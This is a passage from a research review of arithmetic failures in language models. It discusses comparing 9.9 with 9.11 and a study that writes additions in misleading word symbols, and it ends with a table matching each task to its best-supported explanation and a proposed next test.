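A model could also explain a procedure correctly but fail to carry it out without having separate pathways for the two. It writes an explanation step by step, but has to produce an immediate answer in one pass. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly when it worked through them as a teaching example, which is consistent with the finding that writing out steps helps models count. Zhang's evidence for separate pathways relies partly on t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional vectors into a map, and Zhang acknowledges that these maps can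 miss relevant structure.

### Additions disguised as questions

The two meanings of "9.11" suggest that familiar associations might interfere with a calculation. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon et al., 2025) tested this by replacing digits and operators with words. Each prompt contained a dictionary and an addition written in the new symbols. In one, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071. The correct answer was 40896, but a model influenced by the words' usual meanings might answer "Paris".

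The researchers used the same five additions with different kinds of symbols and ran each prompt ten times. They tested four models that developers have since replaced. The table shows the share of all responses with the correct sum:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
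| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that form a request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that form a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Misleading symbols clearly coincided with more errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o and DeepSeek r1 have identical scores in the last four rows, which is unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying mistake. Each row is also based on only five sentences, so one unusually hard sentence can change a score a lot.

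Few errors came from answering the disguised question instead of adding. With the most misleading symbols, r1 answered that question in 10% of responses, gave no clear answer to either task in 16%, and attempted the addition but got it wrong in 34%. GPT-4o always attempted the addition but got it wrong 60% of the time. The words may have made it harder to translate the symbols into digits or disrupted the addition itself.

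De Leeuw and colleagues attribute the errors to interference from the symbols' meaning, but this interference need not be late suppression. The meaning of "capital" could disrupt the calculation well before the last layers, for example when the model looks up which digit the word represents. In a reasoning model such as r1, the mistake could also occur in the written steps, long before the final answer.

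The two can coincide, as they did when late attention heads in GPT-J copied wrong labels from the prompt. De Leeuw and colleagues examined only the models' responses, so their experiment cannot show whether something similar happened. A researcher could test this by having a model solve the same addition in neutral and misleading symbols without writing out steps. If the correct digit is equally easy to decode from the model's activations before the late layers in both versions, but then stops being the top candidate only in the misleading one, late suppression would be a good explanation. If the digit is already harder to decode in the middle layers of the misleading version, the interference begins earlier.

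### The explanation that best fits each task

None of these studies demonstrates late suppression. A missing representation best fits the failures on addition with a distant carry and multiplication in small networks, although the missing item is an intermediate value rather than part of the input. The best explanation varies across the other tasks, and for some the evidence does not single one out.

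| Task | Best explanation so far | Main reason | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with a distant carry | Missing representation of the carry | Models and probes both do worse when the carry depends on the units | A probe for the carry itself |
| Four-digit multiplication in small networks | Missing representation of the running sum | Training the network to encode the sum raises accuracy from below 1% to 99% | The same probe in a large language model |
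| Arithmetic with one-token answers | Weak promotion of the correct answer | Partial rules add slightly less to its logit when the model is wrong | A measurement of how much they raise wrong answers |
| Wrong three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B | Partial information that the output does not express; late suppression or readout misalignment possible | Probes recover most correct first digits | Ablation of late blocks and retraining of the digit rows |
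| Checking a written sum | Routing failure between layers | The check comes before the result, and adding later activations improves it | Adding only the part of the vector that encodes the result |
| Comparing 9.9 with 9.11 | Undecided | Models describe the method correctly but give the wrong verdict | Probes at the answer position |
| Addition in misleading symbols | Interference from the prompt's meaning, at an unknown stage | Accuracy falls as the symbols form more distracting sentences | A layer-by-layer comparison with neutral symbols |
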